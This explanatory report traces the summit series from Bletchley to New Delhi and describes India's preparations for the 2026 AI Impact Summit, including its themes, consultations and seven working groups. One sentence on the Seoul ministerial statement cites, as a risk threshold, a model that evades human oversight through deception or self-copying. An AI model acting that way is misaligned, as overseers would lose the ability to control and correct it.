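# How India prepared for the AI Impact Summit of February 2026

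## The summit series and how India came to host it

The India AI Impact Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence that the Indian government hosted from 16 February 2026 at Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre in New Delhi. It was the fourth in a series of government summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul and Paris. Its three themes were People, Planet and Progress, and it ended with a non-binding declaration.

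The series has no charter and no permanent secretariat. Each host picks the name, agenda and guest list, so a meeting that began as the "AI Safety Summit" could become the "AI Action Summit" and then the "AI Impact Summit" in a little over two years.

### Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris

The first summit had a narrow purpose. The British government called it to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Frontier AI meant general-purpose models at least as capable as the best of the day. On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the text that the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They wrote that such models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether through deliberate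 misuse or loss of control, and they singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write risk-based policies at home, each in its own way, but they set no limits on anyone. The signatories included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.

Some of Bletchley's more lasting results came outside the declaration. Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to test models, and the summit commissioned a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio; ministers described both to the UK Parliament. *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit* (Lele and Pradhan, 2026), an overview from an Indian defence studies institute, reports that AI companies also agreed to give government agencies early access to their models for safety evaluations. The British hosts announced the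 next two meetings at the summit. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) lists a "mini virtual summit" with South Korea within six months and a full one in France a year later.

The Korean meeting, on 21 and 22 May 2024, was bigger than that label suggested. Britain and South Korea co-chaired it, with leaders meeting by video on the first day and ministers meeting on the second. It produced two main political texts with quite different signatories. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, includes both. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' Seoul Declaration and its annex on cooperation in safety science. India did not sign the declaration, but it signed the Ministerial Statement, along with 26 other countries and the EU.

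The Ministerial Statement had the more concrete safety content. Ministers agreed to work out the thresholds at which a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without safeguards. Their examples were a model that meaningfully helps a non-state group acquire chemical or biological weapons, and one that evades human oversight by deception or by copying itself. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. China sent a delegation and joined the discussion, but the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* does not list it as a signatory.

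Sixteen companies also made promises in Seoul by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, China's Zhipu and two firms from the United Arab Emirates. Each agreed to publish a framework for measuring the risks of its most advanced models, to say which risks it would find intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists no Indian company among the original signatories, though its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that other organisations joined later. The commitments were voluntary, and Lele and Pradhan point out that nobody could punish a company for breaking them. They also report a complaint about Seoul that persisted through later summits. The hosts had put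 innovation and inclusion on the agenda beside safety, and critics thought this blurred the focus on safety that had made Bletchley distinctive.

Paris went much further in that direction. President Emmanuel Macron of France and Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India co-chaired the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with participants from more than 100 countries. The final statement lists access to AI and narrowing digital divides first among its priorities, which also cover openness, jobs, energy use and avoiding market concentration (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Its practical measures included a platform to support AI in the public interest and an observatory, with the International Energy Agency, on AI's energy use. On safety, the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep working on transparency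 and on risks to reliable information. The statement does not include the thresholds that ministers had wanted ready for Paris.

Fifty-eight states, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the Paris declaration. The United States and the United Kingdom refused, although Britain had started the summit series and both countries had signed at Bletchley and Seoul. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, noted that France and India got China's signature but not Britain's or the United States'.

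The two governments appear to have had different reasons for not signing. In a July 2025 letter to a member of the House of Lords, the British minister Baroness Twycross wrote that the government agreed with much of the declaration but found that it offered too little practical clarity on global governance and too little on the harder questions of national security. She added that Britain had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity (Twycross, 2025). The United States gave no official explanation, according to Lele and Pradhan, who infer one from Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. Vance warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", as quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Lele and Pradhan also speculate that Britain may have preferred not to antagonise the United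 States, which Britain's stated reasons don't rule out.

The table sets out how four governments that mattered to India's preparations had acted by then.

| Text | United States | United Kingdom | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | signed | signed | signed | signed |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | signed | signed | did not sign | signed |
| Paris statement, 2025 | did not sign | did not sign | signed | signed |

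Of India, the United States, Britain and China, only India signed statements at all three earlier summits, in Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. This record was useful because India wanted both the United States and China at its own summit. India also inherited the unresolved question from Paris of whether the series could still produce a text that the United States would sign.

### From co-chair to host

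India had no publicly known rival to host the summit. Macron invited Modi to give the opening address at the Paris plenary on 11 February 2025. In it, Modi called for common standards on AI and for access to the technology for all, especially in the Global South (a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania). He also announced that India would host the next summit, according to the Indian Prime Minister's Office's *AI is writing the code for humanity in this century*. Macron's office confirmed this the same day, according to NDTV's *India To Host Next AI Summit* (2025).

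India became the next host through that exchange, not through the Paris statement, which lists the AI meetings its signatories were looking forward to, in Kigali, Thailand and elsewhere, but not India's summit. The date was not yet settled either. In Odisha Bytes' *India to host next global AI summit later this year*, S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), expected the summit "later this year", meaning 2025. It took place a full year after Paris.

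MeitY organised the summit. Ashwini Vaishnaw was its minister, Jitin Prasada its junior minister, and Krishnan, as Secretary, its top official. Abhishek Singh, an Additional Secretary in the ministry, was also chief executive of the IndiaAI Mission, the government programme that supplied much of the summit's subject matter. Kavita Bhatia was the mission's chief operating officer. Software Technology Parks of India, which supports technology startups and exporters, managed the exhibition. According to *India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a briefing from the government's Press Information Bureau, MeitY set the policy direction and coordinated with other ministries and the states, while the mission shaped the core themes.

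Those themes closely match the mission's own work. The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 as a five-year programme. It pays for computing power, datasets, Indian-built AI models, training, support for startups and work on safe AI. Lele and Pradhan cite a government release of October 2025 that put the investment at more than ₹10,300 crore (103 billion rupees, or very roughly 1.2 billion US dollars). That figure covers the whole mission and is not a budget for the summit. Lele and Pradhan also report that the mission supports 500 doctoral, 5,000 master's and 8,000 bachelor's students.

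India already had a national programme of this kind, so it had an obvious incentive to build the summit around it. In its January briefing, the government openly promised to turn global discussions into "development outcomes aligned with national priorities" under the mission.

### From the announcement to the end of January 2026

The main public steps were these:

- 11 February 2025: Modi announced in Paris that India would host.
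- 28 May to 12 June 2025: the government ran a public contest for the summit's logo and received 599 entries, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026 Logo Unites Ethics, Heritage, and Modern AI Vision* (2025).
- 18 September 2025: MeitY unveiled the logo and the summit's main contests and events, on the date given by NeGD, the ministry's e-governance division. Vaishnaw, Krishnan, Singh and Bhatia attended, and so did Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist known for work on AI risk, according to Digital India's *Government of India Unveils the Logo and Key Flagship Initiatives* (2025).
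- October 2025 to January 2026: MeitY and state governments held eight regional conferences, from Meghalaya in the north-east to Kerala in the south, to collect local uses of AI and policy suggestions.
- 3 December 2025: Prasada gave parliament the dates 16 to 20 February.
- 29 December 2025: Krishnan told a press conference that organisers had already held more than 300 pre-summit events in over 100 cities in India and abroad, as the state broadcaster reported in News On AIR's *India to host AI Impact Summit in February next year* (2025).
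- January 2026: Modi held a roundtable with twelve AI companies, Vaishnaw made India's case in Davos, and India and France did the same in Washington.
- 21 January 2026: the government published a day-by-day agenda, which it marked as tentative.
- 30 January 2026: Vaishnaw told reporters that 15 heads of state or government had confirmed, and that more than 100 global leaders, chief executives included, would take part, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026 to be held at Bharat Mandapam* (2026).

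For most of 2025 the summit was planned as a two-day meeting on 19 and 20 February 2026. The October release on the logo gave those dates, and so did *India to host AI Impact Summit 2026* (Consulate General of India, Chicago, 2025) on 12 November. Three weeks later Prasada told parliament that the summit would last five days. News On AIR, however, had it starting on the 15th, and Lele and Pradhan, writing on 1 January from an institute in New Delhi, still gave the two-day dates.

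It is fairly clear from the January agenda that the organisers kept the original two days as the diplomatic core and added three days before them for panels, a research symposium, an industry session and the release of casebooks on AI in fields such as health and farming. The opening ceremony, the leaders' plenary and the roundtable of chief executives were all scheduled for 19 February, and the council meeting of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, was scheduled for the 20th. An exhibition ran through all five days.

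Paris had also lasted a week, with two science days and a cultural weekend before the leaders' meeting, so the longer format was not entirely new. But it required more than the guest list and text that a two-day summit of governments needs. Five days with a public exhibition of more than 70,000 square metres also called for exhibitors, crowd control and speakers for several hundred sessions. MeitY made that commitment public less than three months before the summit opened.

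### "The first global AI summit in the Global South"

Indian officials repeated this description in nearly everything they published about the summit. It has two versions, and only one is safe to repeat.

In December 2025, the government told parliament that the summit would be the first in the series begun at Bletchley Park to be held in the Global South (Press Information Bureau, *India-AI Impact Summit 2026 reflects India's growing role in global AI discussions*, 2025). This is true, because the earlier hosts were Britain and France, which are not developing countries, and South Korea, which is in Asia but is a rich member of the OECD.

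The broad version drops the reference to the series. The January briefing described the summit as the first global AI summit to be hosted in the Global South, and the ministry's wording in NeGD's *India AI Impact Summit Receives Phenomenal Global Response* was "first-ever". This is hard to defend, because Rwanda had hosted the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali ten months earlier, in April 2025, and the December answer to parliament lists that meeting among the summits that India's would follow. The Paris signatories, including India, had also named Kigali as a milestone, along with the World AI Conference in Shanghai and a global forum on AI ethics that Thailand was to host with UNESCO. Shanghai is the weakest of these examples, since whether China belongs to the Global South is disputed. India itself had hosted an intergovernmental AI summit in December 2023, when the Global Partnership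 on AI held its annual summit in New Delhi.

It is fair to reply that these were different kinds of meeting. Kigali was about Africa, the Thai forum was about ethics, and the Global Partnership has a fixed membership that leaves out China. None of them belonged to the line of summits at which the American, Chinese and European governments had negotiated common texts alongside the leading AI companies. But this reply supports only the narrow version of the claim.

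Even the narrow version of the claim is only about where the summit was held. Developing countries had taken part from the start, as the signatures to the Bletchley declaration show, and India had already co-chaired an earlier summit. Hosting also gave India control of the agenda.

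## The agenda and the aims behind it

India began to use that control in June 2025, four months after Paris, by asking the public what the summit should be about.

### The consultation of June 2025

MeitY ran an online consultation from 6 to 30 June on MyGov, the government's website for public participation. According to MyGov's *Public Consultation* (2025), the ministry wanted suggestions on "themes, outcomes, priorities, and more" from citizens, students, researchers, startups and civil society. The page lists 645 submissions, but the number of respondents is lower because one person's entry appears three times in a row.

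Some entries listed possible slogans. Others came from organisations with policy staff, such as the Future of Privacy Forum, an international non-profit, which proposed three themes: technologies that protect privacy, the internal rules companies need when they adopt AI, and the safety of AI agents. A startup co-founder wanted a track on using AI to clear the backlog of court cases. Another respondent suggested that every summit publish an annual report on AI's effects.

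The ministry also held five virtual meetings in June. More than 300 people or organisations took part, according to *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Governance* (2025), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring. A later MeitY release, reprinted by The Samikhsya as *India AI Impact Summit 2026 to focus on ‘Democratizing AI’*, gave a figure of more than 500 organisations, which may include meetings held after June.

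The effect of the answers is less clear. In early August, Crowell & Moring listed four proposed themes: democratisation of AI, social impact, safe and trustworthy AI, and AI for the Global South. By 18 September, Digital India's *Logo and Key Flagship Initiatives for the India-AI Impact Summit 2026 unveiled* (2025) listed seven: human capital, inclusion, safe and trusted AI, resilience, science, democratising AI resources, and social good. The Global South was no longer a separate theme, but nearly all seven addressed it. "Social Good" later became "AI for Economic Growth and Social Good".

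MeitY says the consultations shaped these themes, but its release does not identify any suggestion the ministry adopted. The organisers' later account of their safety work includes privacy-enhancing technologies, as the Future of Privacy Forum had wanted, but not the safety of AI agents.

The agenda's top-level themes were probably never open to consultation. In late June, while the MyGov page was still taking answers, an Indian official told a session of the Internet Governance Forum in Norway that Modi had already chosen "people, planet, and progress". The captions in the forum's *Open Forum #82 Catalyzing Equitable AI Impact* (2025) give the speaker's name as Abhishek Agarwal, apparently a mistake for Abhishek Singh, the head of the IndiaAI Mission.

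### People, Planet and Progress

The organisers call the three themes sutras, a Sanskrit word for guiding principles or threads. IndiaAI, the division that runs the mission, defined them at length in a background note that it wrote while the summit was still a two-day meeting:

- People: AI must serve humanity in all its diversity. This covers human development, systems that work across languages, genders, cultures and disabilities, and frameworks for deploying AI safely.
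- Planet: developers should make AI use fewer resources, and governments and researchers should use it for climate resilience, environmental protection and scientific discovery.
- Progress: countries should share the benefits of AI fairly. This means wider access to datasets, computing power and models, and the use of AI in health care, education, government and farming.

The wording changed slightly over time. The Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), published eight days before the opening, says in its definition of People that AI "safeguards rights" and "builds trust". The mention of rights was new, and the definition no longer included the word "safe". These changes shouldn't be given much weight, because safety kept its own working group.

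A bigger problem is that almost any respectable AI project would fit under at least one of the themes. The idea of "impact" was supposed to give the agenda its focus.

IndiaAI justified the word "impact" by arguing that governments had already produced AI principles at the G20, resolutions at the United Nations, an African declaration and a Hamburg declaration, while AI resources remained concentrated in a few countries and companies. The summit was therefore meant to move "beyond aspirational frameworks toward concrete, measurable impact". Outside observers accepted that the emphasis had changed. The Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva*, a civil society paper, traces the summit series' shift in focus from safety to action to impact.

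### From a theme to a farmer's phone

International working groups would start from each theme and write recommendations or design shared platforms. Leaders would endorse the results, and countries would then use them at home. Crop advice for farmers in regional languages is a good example of how this would work.

Farming, one of the fields IndiaAI listed under Progress, went to the working group on economic growth and social good, whose Indian co-chair was Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. IndiaAI's *AI for Economic Growth & Social Good* reports the group's view that useful projects stay small because people lack skills, knowledge is scattered, systems don't work together, and nobody has the right incentives to spread them. The group met in Lucknow on 12 January 2026, according to Elets eGov's *IndiaAI Convenes Hybrid Working Group Meeting on AI for Economic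 Growth* (2026).

The organisers scheduled a casebook of AI uses in agriculture for release on 17 February. The summit also produced a platform called the Global AI Impact Commons, which The Asia Group's *The Big Picture India's AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability* describes as a way to share successful uses so that others can replicate them. The group's work also fed into a session on farming and food that covered data sharing and making systems compatible, according to the OECD's *Revisit the OECD.AI Observatory’s activities at the India AI Impact Summit 2026*.

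India had its own examples to contribute. The best known is Kisan e-Mitra, a government chatbot that the Press Information Bureau presented in January as a source of local agricultural information in regional languages. According to the bureau's more exact February briefing, farmers speak to the chatbot in any of 11 languages to use the services of PM-Kisan, an income support scheme. This is not really crop advice. The chatbot handles more than 20,000 queries a day and had answered over 9.5 million, the bureau reports.

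Bharat-VISTAAR is closer to the promise. The government proposed it in the 2026–27 budget as a multilingual platform that would combine official digital farm records with the crop practices recommended by India's agricultural research council to give location-specific advice. It was still a proposal in February. The state of Maharashtra had a platform called MahaVISTAAR, which the non-profit EkStep Foundation helped develop, according to Digital Watch's *AI for agriculture*. Digital Watch's *AI Meets Agriculture* reports that speakers at a summit session with the World Bank treated the state's work as a model for India and other countries.

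These tools came from Indian ministries, states and non-profits, so their success at home is little evidence that the summit's mechanism worked. The test is whether a second country adopts one. Cina Lawson, Togo's digital minister, explained to the Internet Governance Forum why that is difficult. Her country still struggled with connectivity and reliable electricity, and it often lacked data to apply an algorithm to. For this reason, Togo had relied on satellite images and mobile phone records during the pandemic. Togo's farm ministry could learn from a casebook what Maharashtra did, but it would still need the farm records that such a system requires.

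### What would count as success

India's stated aims can be summarized as practical outcomes, inclusion with affordable access, and safe AI. The January documents set no measurable target for any of them. The Press Information Bureau promised "measurable social and economic outcomes" in its briefing of 20 January. Its list of expected outcomes includes stronger governance frameworks, better skills, more awareness and lasting partnerships, but gives no baseline, number or deadline. The only numerical forecasts are for the exhibition and the prize money.

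The obvious measure of practical outcomes is whether a tool reaches many people and improves something they care about, such as a harvest or the wait for a diagnosis. Improvement is harder to measure than use. The Press Information Bureau reports that AI advice raised farm productivity by "up to 30–50%" in some deployments, including ones in Andhra Pradesh and Maharashtra. But it gives no crop, period or comparison group, so the figure can't serve as a baseline.

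Inclusion and affordable access would have been the easiest aim to quantify, because India already published relevant figures. The government's translation platform, Bhashini, handled more than 36 languages in text and 22 in speech. Subsidised computing power cost under ₹100 an hour, compared with a global rate that the government put at more than ₹200. These figures describe India's own programme, but MeitY could also have set a price at which researchers in partner countries would be able to rent computing time, or a standard of accuracy for languages that AI handles badly.

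IndiaAI defined safe AI unusually, mostly as access to tools. According to its background note, poorer countries lack the means to test systems before deployment, audit algorithms, detect bias or make a model "unlearn" data, and the working group should make these means more widely available. By that definition, the group would succeed if a regulator in a developing country could check a system before the public depended on it. India was still setting up its own AI Safety Institute in February. People also disputed whether this approach gave safety an adequate place on the agenda.

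The government sometimes used "measurable" very loosely. Under the heading "Measurable Outcomes in Efficient AI Development", the Press Information Bureau lists a projected rise in India's data centre capacity from about 960 megawatts to 9.2 gigawatts by 2030, India's share of AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and investments by Microsoft, Amazon and Google. All of these can be measured, but none shows whether AI development is efficient. A nearly tenfold rise in data centre capacity would, if anything, make the aims of the Planet theme harder to meet.

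The lack of targets is defensible, but the organisers already knew the reasons for it when they chose to promise measurable impact. More than 100 countries took part in the working groups, and a target announced by India alone in January would have pre-empted them. The summit series also has no secretariat to check results once the host changes.

### How much changed from Paris

The agenda changed less from the Paris summit than the new name suggests. Most of the subjects on the New Delhi agenda were already in the Paris statement, which India had helped to prepare as co-chair.

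| Subject | Paris statement, 2025 | New Delhi agenda, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | first of the listed priorities | wider access to computing power, data and models |
| Concentration | avoid concentration in the market | spread AI resources among more countries |
| Energy | an observatory on AI's energy use | frugal AI that works where resources are scarce |
| Jobs | a listed priority | skills and workforce transitions |
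| Safety | note earlier commitments, continue work on transparency | give every country tools to oversee AI |

The Paris text and IndiaAI's note both treat the dominance of a few AI companies as a problem. The Paris text framed it as a matter of markets, which points towards competition policy. IndiaAI's note proposed giving more countries the means to build and use AI, and warned against relying only on regulation that "may stifle innovation". That position was also easier for the United States and its companies to accept.

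Lele and Pradhan see the New Delhi summit as a move from frameworks and declarations to acting on them. They criticise the Paris summit for what they see as a deliberate reduction in ambition and weak recognition of AI safety. India's claim to be leaving political statements behind was not new, since France had called its meeting the *Action* Summit and launched practical projects there. India added a focus on particular uses of AI, in farming, health and education, and standing groups to prepare them.

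Henri Verdier, the French ambassador who moderated the Internet Governance Forum session, described the summits as complementary. He said the first dealt with risk, "and that was right"; Paris took up innovation, governance and the environment; and India would add development. The summits complement each other only if later hosts continue what earlier ones started, but IndiaAI's background note, like the Paris statement, leaves out the risk thresholds promised in Seoul.

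### Deployment first, and the charge that it commits nobody

Krishnan, the top official at MeitY, explained the reasoning behind the agenda at a press conference around the new year. He was worried that AI would end up in a few places under the control of a few companies. If every country had computing power, models and data, he argued, developers could build tools suited to their own societies. The Samikhsya quotes him as saying that farms, clinics, schools and factories could then use those tools, which would spread gains in productivity much further.

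The starting point is well supported. Amandeep Singh Gill, the United Nations envoy on technology, told the Internet Governance Forum that all of Africa had fewer than a thousand GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Tomas Lamanauskas of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology, said Africa had 17% of the world's people and 1.8% of its data centres. He also cited surveys in which about 70% of people in the Global South thought AI might help them, while about 75% in richer countries feared for their jobs. A government with hopeful voters and little computing infrastructure can easily see missing out on AI as the more pressing danger.

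The later steps are weaker, because a country can use a great deal of AI without gaining much control over it. Sharad Sharma, founder of the Indian technology think tank iSPIRT and a supporter of the summit, made this point at the same session. He said India might get better teachers, doctors and medical devices from AI while foreign companies supplied the models and kept most of the value. Sharma wanted public infrastructure for data and a new approach to regulation, and warned that without a fresh start the participants would be "just a talking shop". Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026), in *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means for the Future*, saw the same bargain continuing after the summit, with countries of the Global South offering their resources, land and populations to help companies scale AI. The argument for deployment therefore depends heavily on the promise of affordable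 access, without which deployment would mostly give existing suppliers a larger market.

Critics also doubted that aims this broad bound anyone to anything. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, called the promised benefits for development, workers and the climate unsubstantiated in *Reframing Impact Beyond Impact Lingo* (2026), and urged people to compare promises with results. The Global Partnership on AI was a discouraging precedent. Governments had set it up to turn ideas into projects, but Lele and Pradhan note that it had no way of holding anyone to account for carrying them out.

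The organisers replied that this summit would produce things people could use. The ministry said India was moving the conversation "from intent to impact", according to Northeast Herald's *India's AI Impact Summit promises a game-changing future for technology and society* (2026). On the last day, Vaishnaw told reporters that the summit had led to real collaborations and memoranda of understanding, not just commitments on paper, according to Digital Watch's *Press Briefing by HMIT Ashwani Vaishnav on AI Impact Summit 2026*. But a memorandum of understanding is itself usually a non-binding document, and its worth depends on what the parties do next.

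A second defence came from the Indian weekly Organiser, whose *Strategic outcomes of the India AI Summit* (2026) concedes that the texts are not binding but calls them necessary precursors to binding agreements. That may turn out to be true, but when the OECD's AI principles of 2019 led the G20 to endorse similar ones, those were also voluntary.

Lele and Pradhan recommended a middle course of keeping the mechanisms voluntary but making them accountable. The respondent who asked for annual impact reports in June 2025 had proposed a simple way to do this, but the January briefings did not include it. At the summit, thirteen companies accepted a narrower version, promising to publish statistics on AI use before the next summit.

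## The seven working groups

Seven international working groups had about three months to turn the summit's themes into texts that governments could accept. The group on inclusion first met online on 17 November 2025. Speakers presented the groups' results on 18 February 2026, the third day of the summit and the day before the leaders' plenary, according to Digital India's *India’s vision for responsible innovation is guiding light for Global AI journey*.

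### From an issue note to a final text

Each group had an Indian leader and partner countries. India probably had the senior role in practice, since an Indian secretariat sent the invitations and Indian cities hosted the January meetings. Indian diplomats described the inclusion group as led by India, with Switzerland and Nigeria as co-chairs, and Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report* describes India as chairing all seven groups. IndiaAI's web pages, however, call the Indian leader a "co-chair", which suggests a partnership of equals.

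The invitation to the inclusion group shows how the process began. The Embassy of India in Lima's *Cumbre sobre el impacto de la IA en la India 2026* (2025) invited government representatives to a 90-minute online meeting and asked diplomatic missions to pass the invitation on to the relevant ministries. It enclosed an issue note, a paper with questions to guide the discussion. The embassy posted the invitation and the note on a Saturday, and the meeting began the following Monday at 5 p.m. in India and 6.30 a.m. in Peru. The embassy may have told Peru's government earlier by other means, but if it didn't, a small ministry had one weekend to form a view on the note.

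Governments could then comment in writing. Members of the public could send up to 2,000 characters, perhaps 300 words, through a form on each group's web page. Some outside organisations also tried to influence the drafting. Carnegie, for example, intended its own dialogue to feed into the groups' "zero drafts", the diplomatic term for first texts that nobody has yet agreed to.

In January the groups held hybrid meetings. The one in Mumbai included a day-long public conference on AI in science, open to anyone who registered, which ended with a closed-door meeting of the working group. The official releases on Guwahati and Mumbai list the speakers and summarise their arguments, but contain almost nothing about what governments negotiated. The final drafts followed after January, and then the published documents.

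| Group | Indian co-chair and partner countries | Question | January meeting | Final document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human capital | T. G. Sitharam, former head of India's council for technical education | How can students and workers prepare for AI? | Guwahati, 5–6 January | Guiding principles on reskilling; playbook on fair transitions |
| Inclusion for social empowerment | Rajesh Aggarwal, Chief Secretary of Maharashtra; Switzerland, Nigeria | How can AI serve people whom technology often leaves out? | Hyderabad, 16 January | Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI |
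| Science | Abhay Karandikar, Secretary for science and technology; Canada, Singapore | How can researchers everywhere use AI and trust the results? | Mumbai, 8 January | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Pankaj Agarwal, Secretary for power; France | How can AI work with less energy, water and computing power? | Bengaluru, 20 January | Guiding principles on efficient AI; playbook on infrastructure |
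| Economic growth and social good | Debjani Ghosh, NITI Aayog; Netherlands, Indonesia | How can successful pilot projects spread? | Lucknow, 12 January | Global AI Impact Commons |
| Democratising AI resources | an Indian chair with partner countries | How can more countries get computing power, data and models? | Chennai, 10 January, or none known | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Safe and trusted AI | an Indian chair with partner countries | How can countries share tools for trustworthy AI? | Chennai, 10 January, or none known | Framework for the Trusted AI Commons |

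Only six cities are known to have hosted January meetings of the seven working groups. Five of the meetings clearly belong to a particular group, but Digital India's *AI Impact Summit Working Group Meeting in Chennai* gives only a date and a place for the sixth. By elimination, the Chennai meeting was for either the group on AI resources or the one on safe AI. The other group has no known January meeting.

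Even the groups that did meet had very little time to negotiate anything demanding among dozens of governments. The resilience group met in Bengaluru on 20 January, 29 days before the results were due. The finished results are principles, playbooks, networks and platforms, which seem to reflect that schedule. South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) reports that the summit's declaration "takes note" of them, a diplomatic phrase for acknowledging a document without promising to carry it out.

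### Human capital

The human capital group dealt with education, training and the loss of jobs to automation. Sitharam, its Indian co-chair, had run AICTE, the council that oversees technical education in India, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Guwahati to Host Human Capital Working Group Meeting* (2026). The group met at the Indian Institute of Technology in Guwahati, one of India's national engineering universities.

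Syedain Abbasi, a senior official of the host state, Assam, gave the bluntest warning of the first day. He accepted that the hype around AI resembled the hype around past technologies, but thought AI was fundamentally different because it increasingly acts as an autonomous agent. He argued that a few global companies held most of the capability, and that this threatened the outsourcing and IT services that much Indian employment had been built on. He wanted India to have its own computing power and to offer training suited to people's different levels of schooling. The Press Information Bureau's release *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), IndiaAI, Government of Assam* (2026) also records a milder warning from his colleague K. S. Gopinath Narayan, who asked policymakers to favour AI that assists workers over AI that replaces them.

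Gautam Barua, a former director of the institute, suggested how that might work. Schools and universities try to produce individual experts, which takes years and reaches few people. Barua argued that AI tools built for a particular field could instead raise the competence of many ordinary workers. He wanted India to control these tools, and he wanted social protection for people displaced by automation.

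That last condition is important because a tool that assists some workers can also replace others. If it lets a novice do most of an expert's work, the novice gains, but an employer may need fewer experts or pay them less. Members of a panel on women's employment expected automation to hit entry-level jobs, wage gaps to widen and women to get less of the new training. They recommended training tied to the tools employers were adopting, and AI whose decisions people can understand.

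The group produced two texts. The Guiding Principles for Reskilling in the Age of AI are voluntary, according to *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, a summary by the civil society project CADE. The Equitable AI Transitions Playbook is a guide to helping workers and communities adapt to AI. Governments and employers are free to ignore both. Governments would still have to fund social protection, the expensive part of Barua's proposal, from their national budgets.

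Abbasi's warning also had little effect on how the government talked about jobs. In February the Press Information Bureau said AI could create millions of jobs in India's technology services, the sector Abbasi was worried about. In April an official follow-up programme from NeGD (2026) presented AI as likely to generate new opportunities much as earlier technologies had, although Abbasi had warned that those technologies might be a poor guide. The official accounts assert this comparison without arguing for it, though the optimists may be right.

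The speakers on the first day were civil servants, academics, consultants and people from companies and education ventures. Nobody on the published list came from a trade union or a foreign government. The purpose, stated repeatedly in the release, was to inform national policy, which is odd for a meeting of an international group. The first day was a domestic conference about jobs in India, though foreign officials may have joined online or on the second day.

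### Inclusion for social empowerment

According to the November invitation, the inclusion group was to find solutions and models that would let AI widen participation "across languages, abilities, geographies, and cultures". The Press Information Bureau later used the phrase "inclusive by design", which means building for, say, a blind user or a speaker of a small language from the start, when the system is still easy to change.

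Digital India's *AI Impact Summit Working Group Meeting in Hyderabad* dates the group's meeting at IIT Hyderabad to 16 January. AI Spectrum India's *India Pushes Inclusive AI Ahead of Impact Summit 2026* again describes the participants as advancing "national deliberations". Construction World's *IndiaAI Hosts Inclusion-Focused AI Working Group at IIT Hyderabad* (2026) reports that speakers wanted developers to consider trust and social context, and to build on India's digital public infrastructure, the shared government systems people already use to identify themselves and receive services.

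India has a good reason to build AI services on existing government systems. The Press Information Bureau cites an October 2025 NITI Aayog report on the country's 490 million informal workers, who work without formal contracts or protection. For them, a voice service that works through an existing government system could be far more useful than a new app. But this approach is much harder for a country that has no such system.

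The final document proposes an Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI, a voluntary platform for joint projects. Its text lists "languages, abilities, genders, geographies, and cultures". Gender was missing from the November list, so its addition is one of the few changes an outsider can trace between the start and end of the process. The Guwahati panel on women may have contributed to this, or a government may have asked for it.

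The alliance also has the weakest standing of the five groups' results. South Centre calls it "proposed", and the declaration mentions only developing a platform for exchanging lessons on AI and social empowerment. The alliance asks governments and organisations to join and share what they know, so a blind user would notice a difference only after a member had paid for a project.

### Science

IndiaAI's *Science Working Group* describes two problems. The first is that researchers in many countries lack computing power, usable data and institutions strong enough to work with either, so a few places lead AI-driven science and everyone else depends on them. The second, which also affects rich countries, is that many AI results are hard to reproduce because other teams can't see the data or the model, or can't afford to run it again. IndiaAI wanted openness, reproducibility and safety to become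 the default.

The IndiaAI Mission, the government of Maharashtra and two AI groups at IIT Bombay jointly held the Mumbai conference on 8 January. Speakers discussed how to judge public spending on AI research and how to get real-world results from it, according to the Press Information Bureau (2026). Maharashtra's top agriculture official was one of the three people who chaired the closing session, which fits the summit's preference for applied work.

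The group produced the International Network of AI for Science Institutions, which is meant to connect scientific communities and pool their research capacity. It is aimed more at research institutions than at ministries. This is a sensible answer to the first problem if institutions with a lot of computing power agree to share it with those that have little. CADE describes the network as voluntary, so a well-equipped laboratory can join without contributing anything.

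Reproducibility instead needed agreed rules about what researchers publish with a result. A network could write such rules later, but South Centre's description of its purpose doesn't mention them.

### Resilience, innovation and efficiency

The resilience group addressed the large amounts of electricity and water needed to train large models. IndiaAI's *Resilience, Innovation, & Efficiency Working Group* cites a projection that data centres will use nearly 3% of the world's electricity by 2030. IndiaAI argues that these demands make the most resource-intensive systems unworkable in much of the Global South, where power is scarce and water often is too. It proposes "lightweight architectures" and better-organised computation, meaning smaller models that do fewer calculations for each answer.

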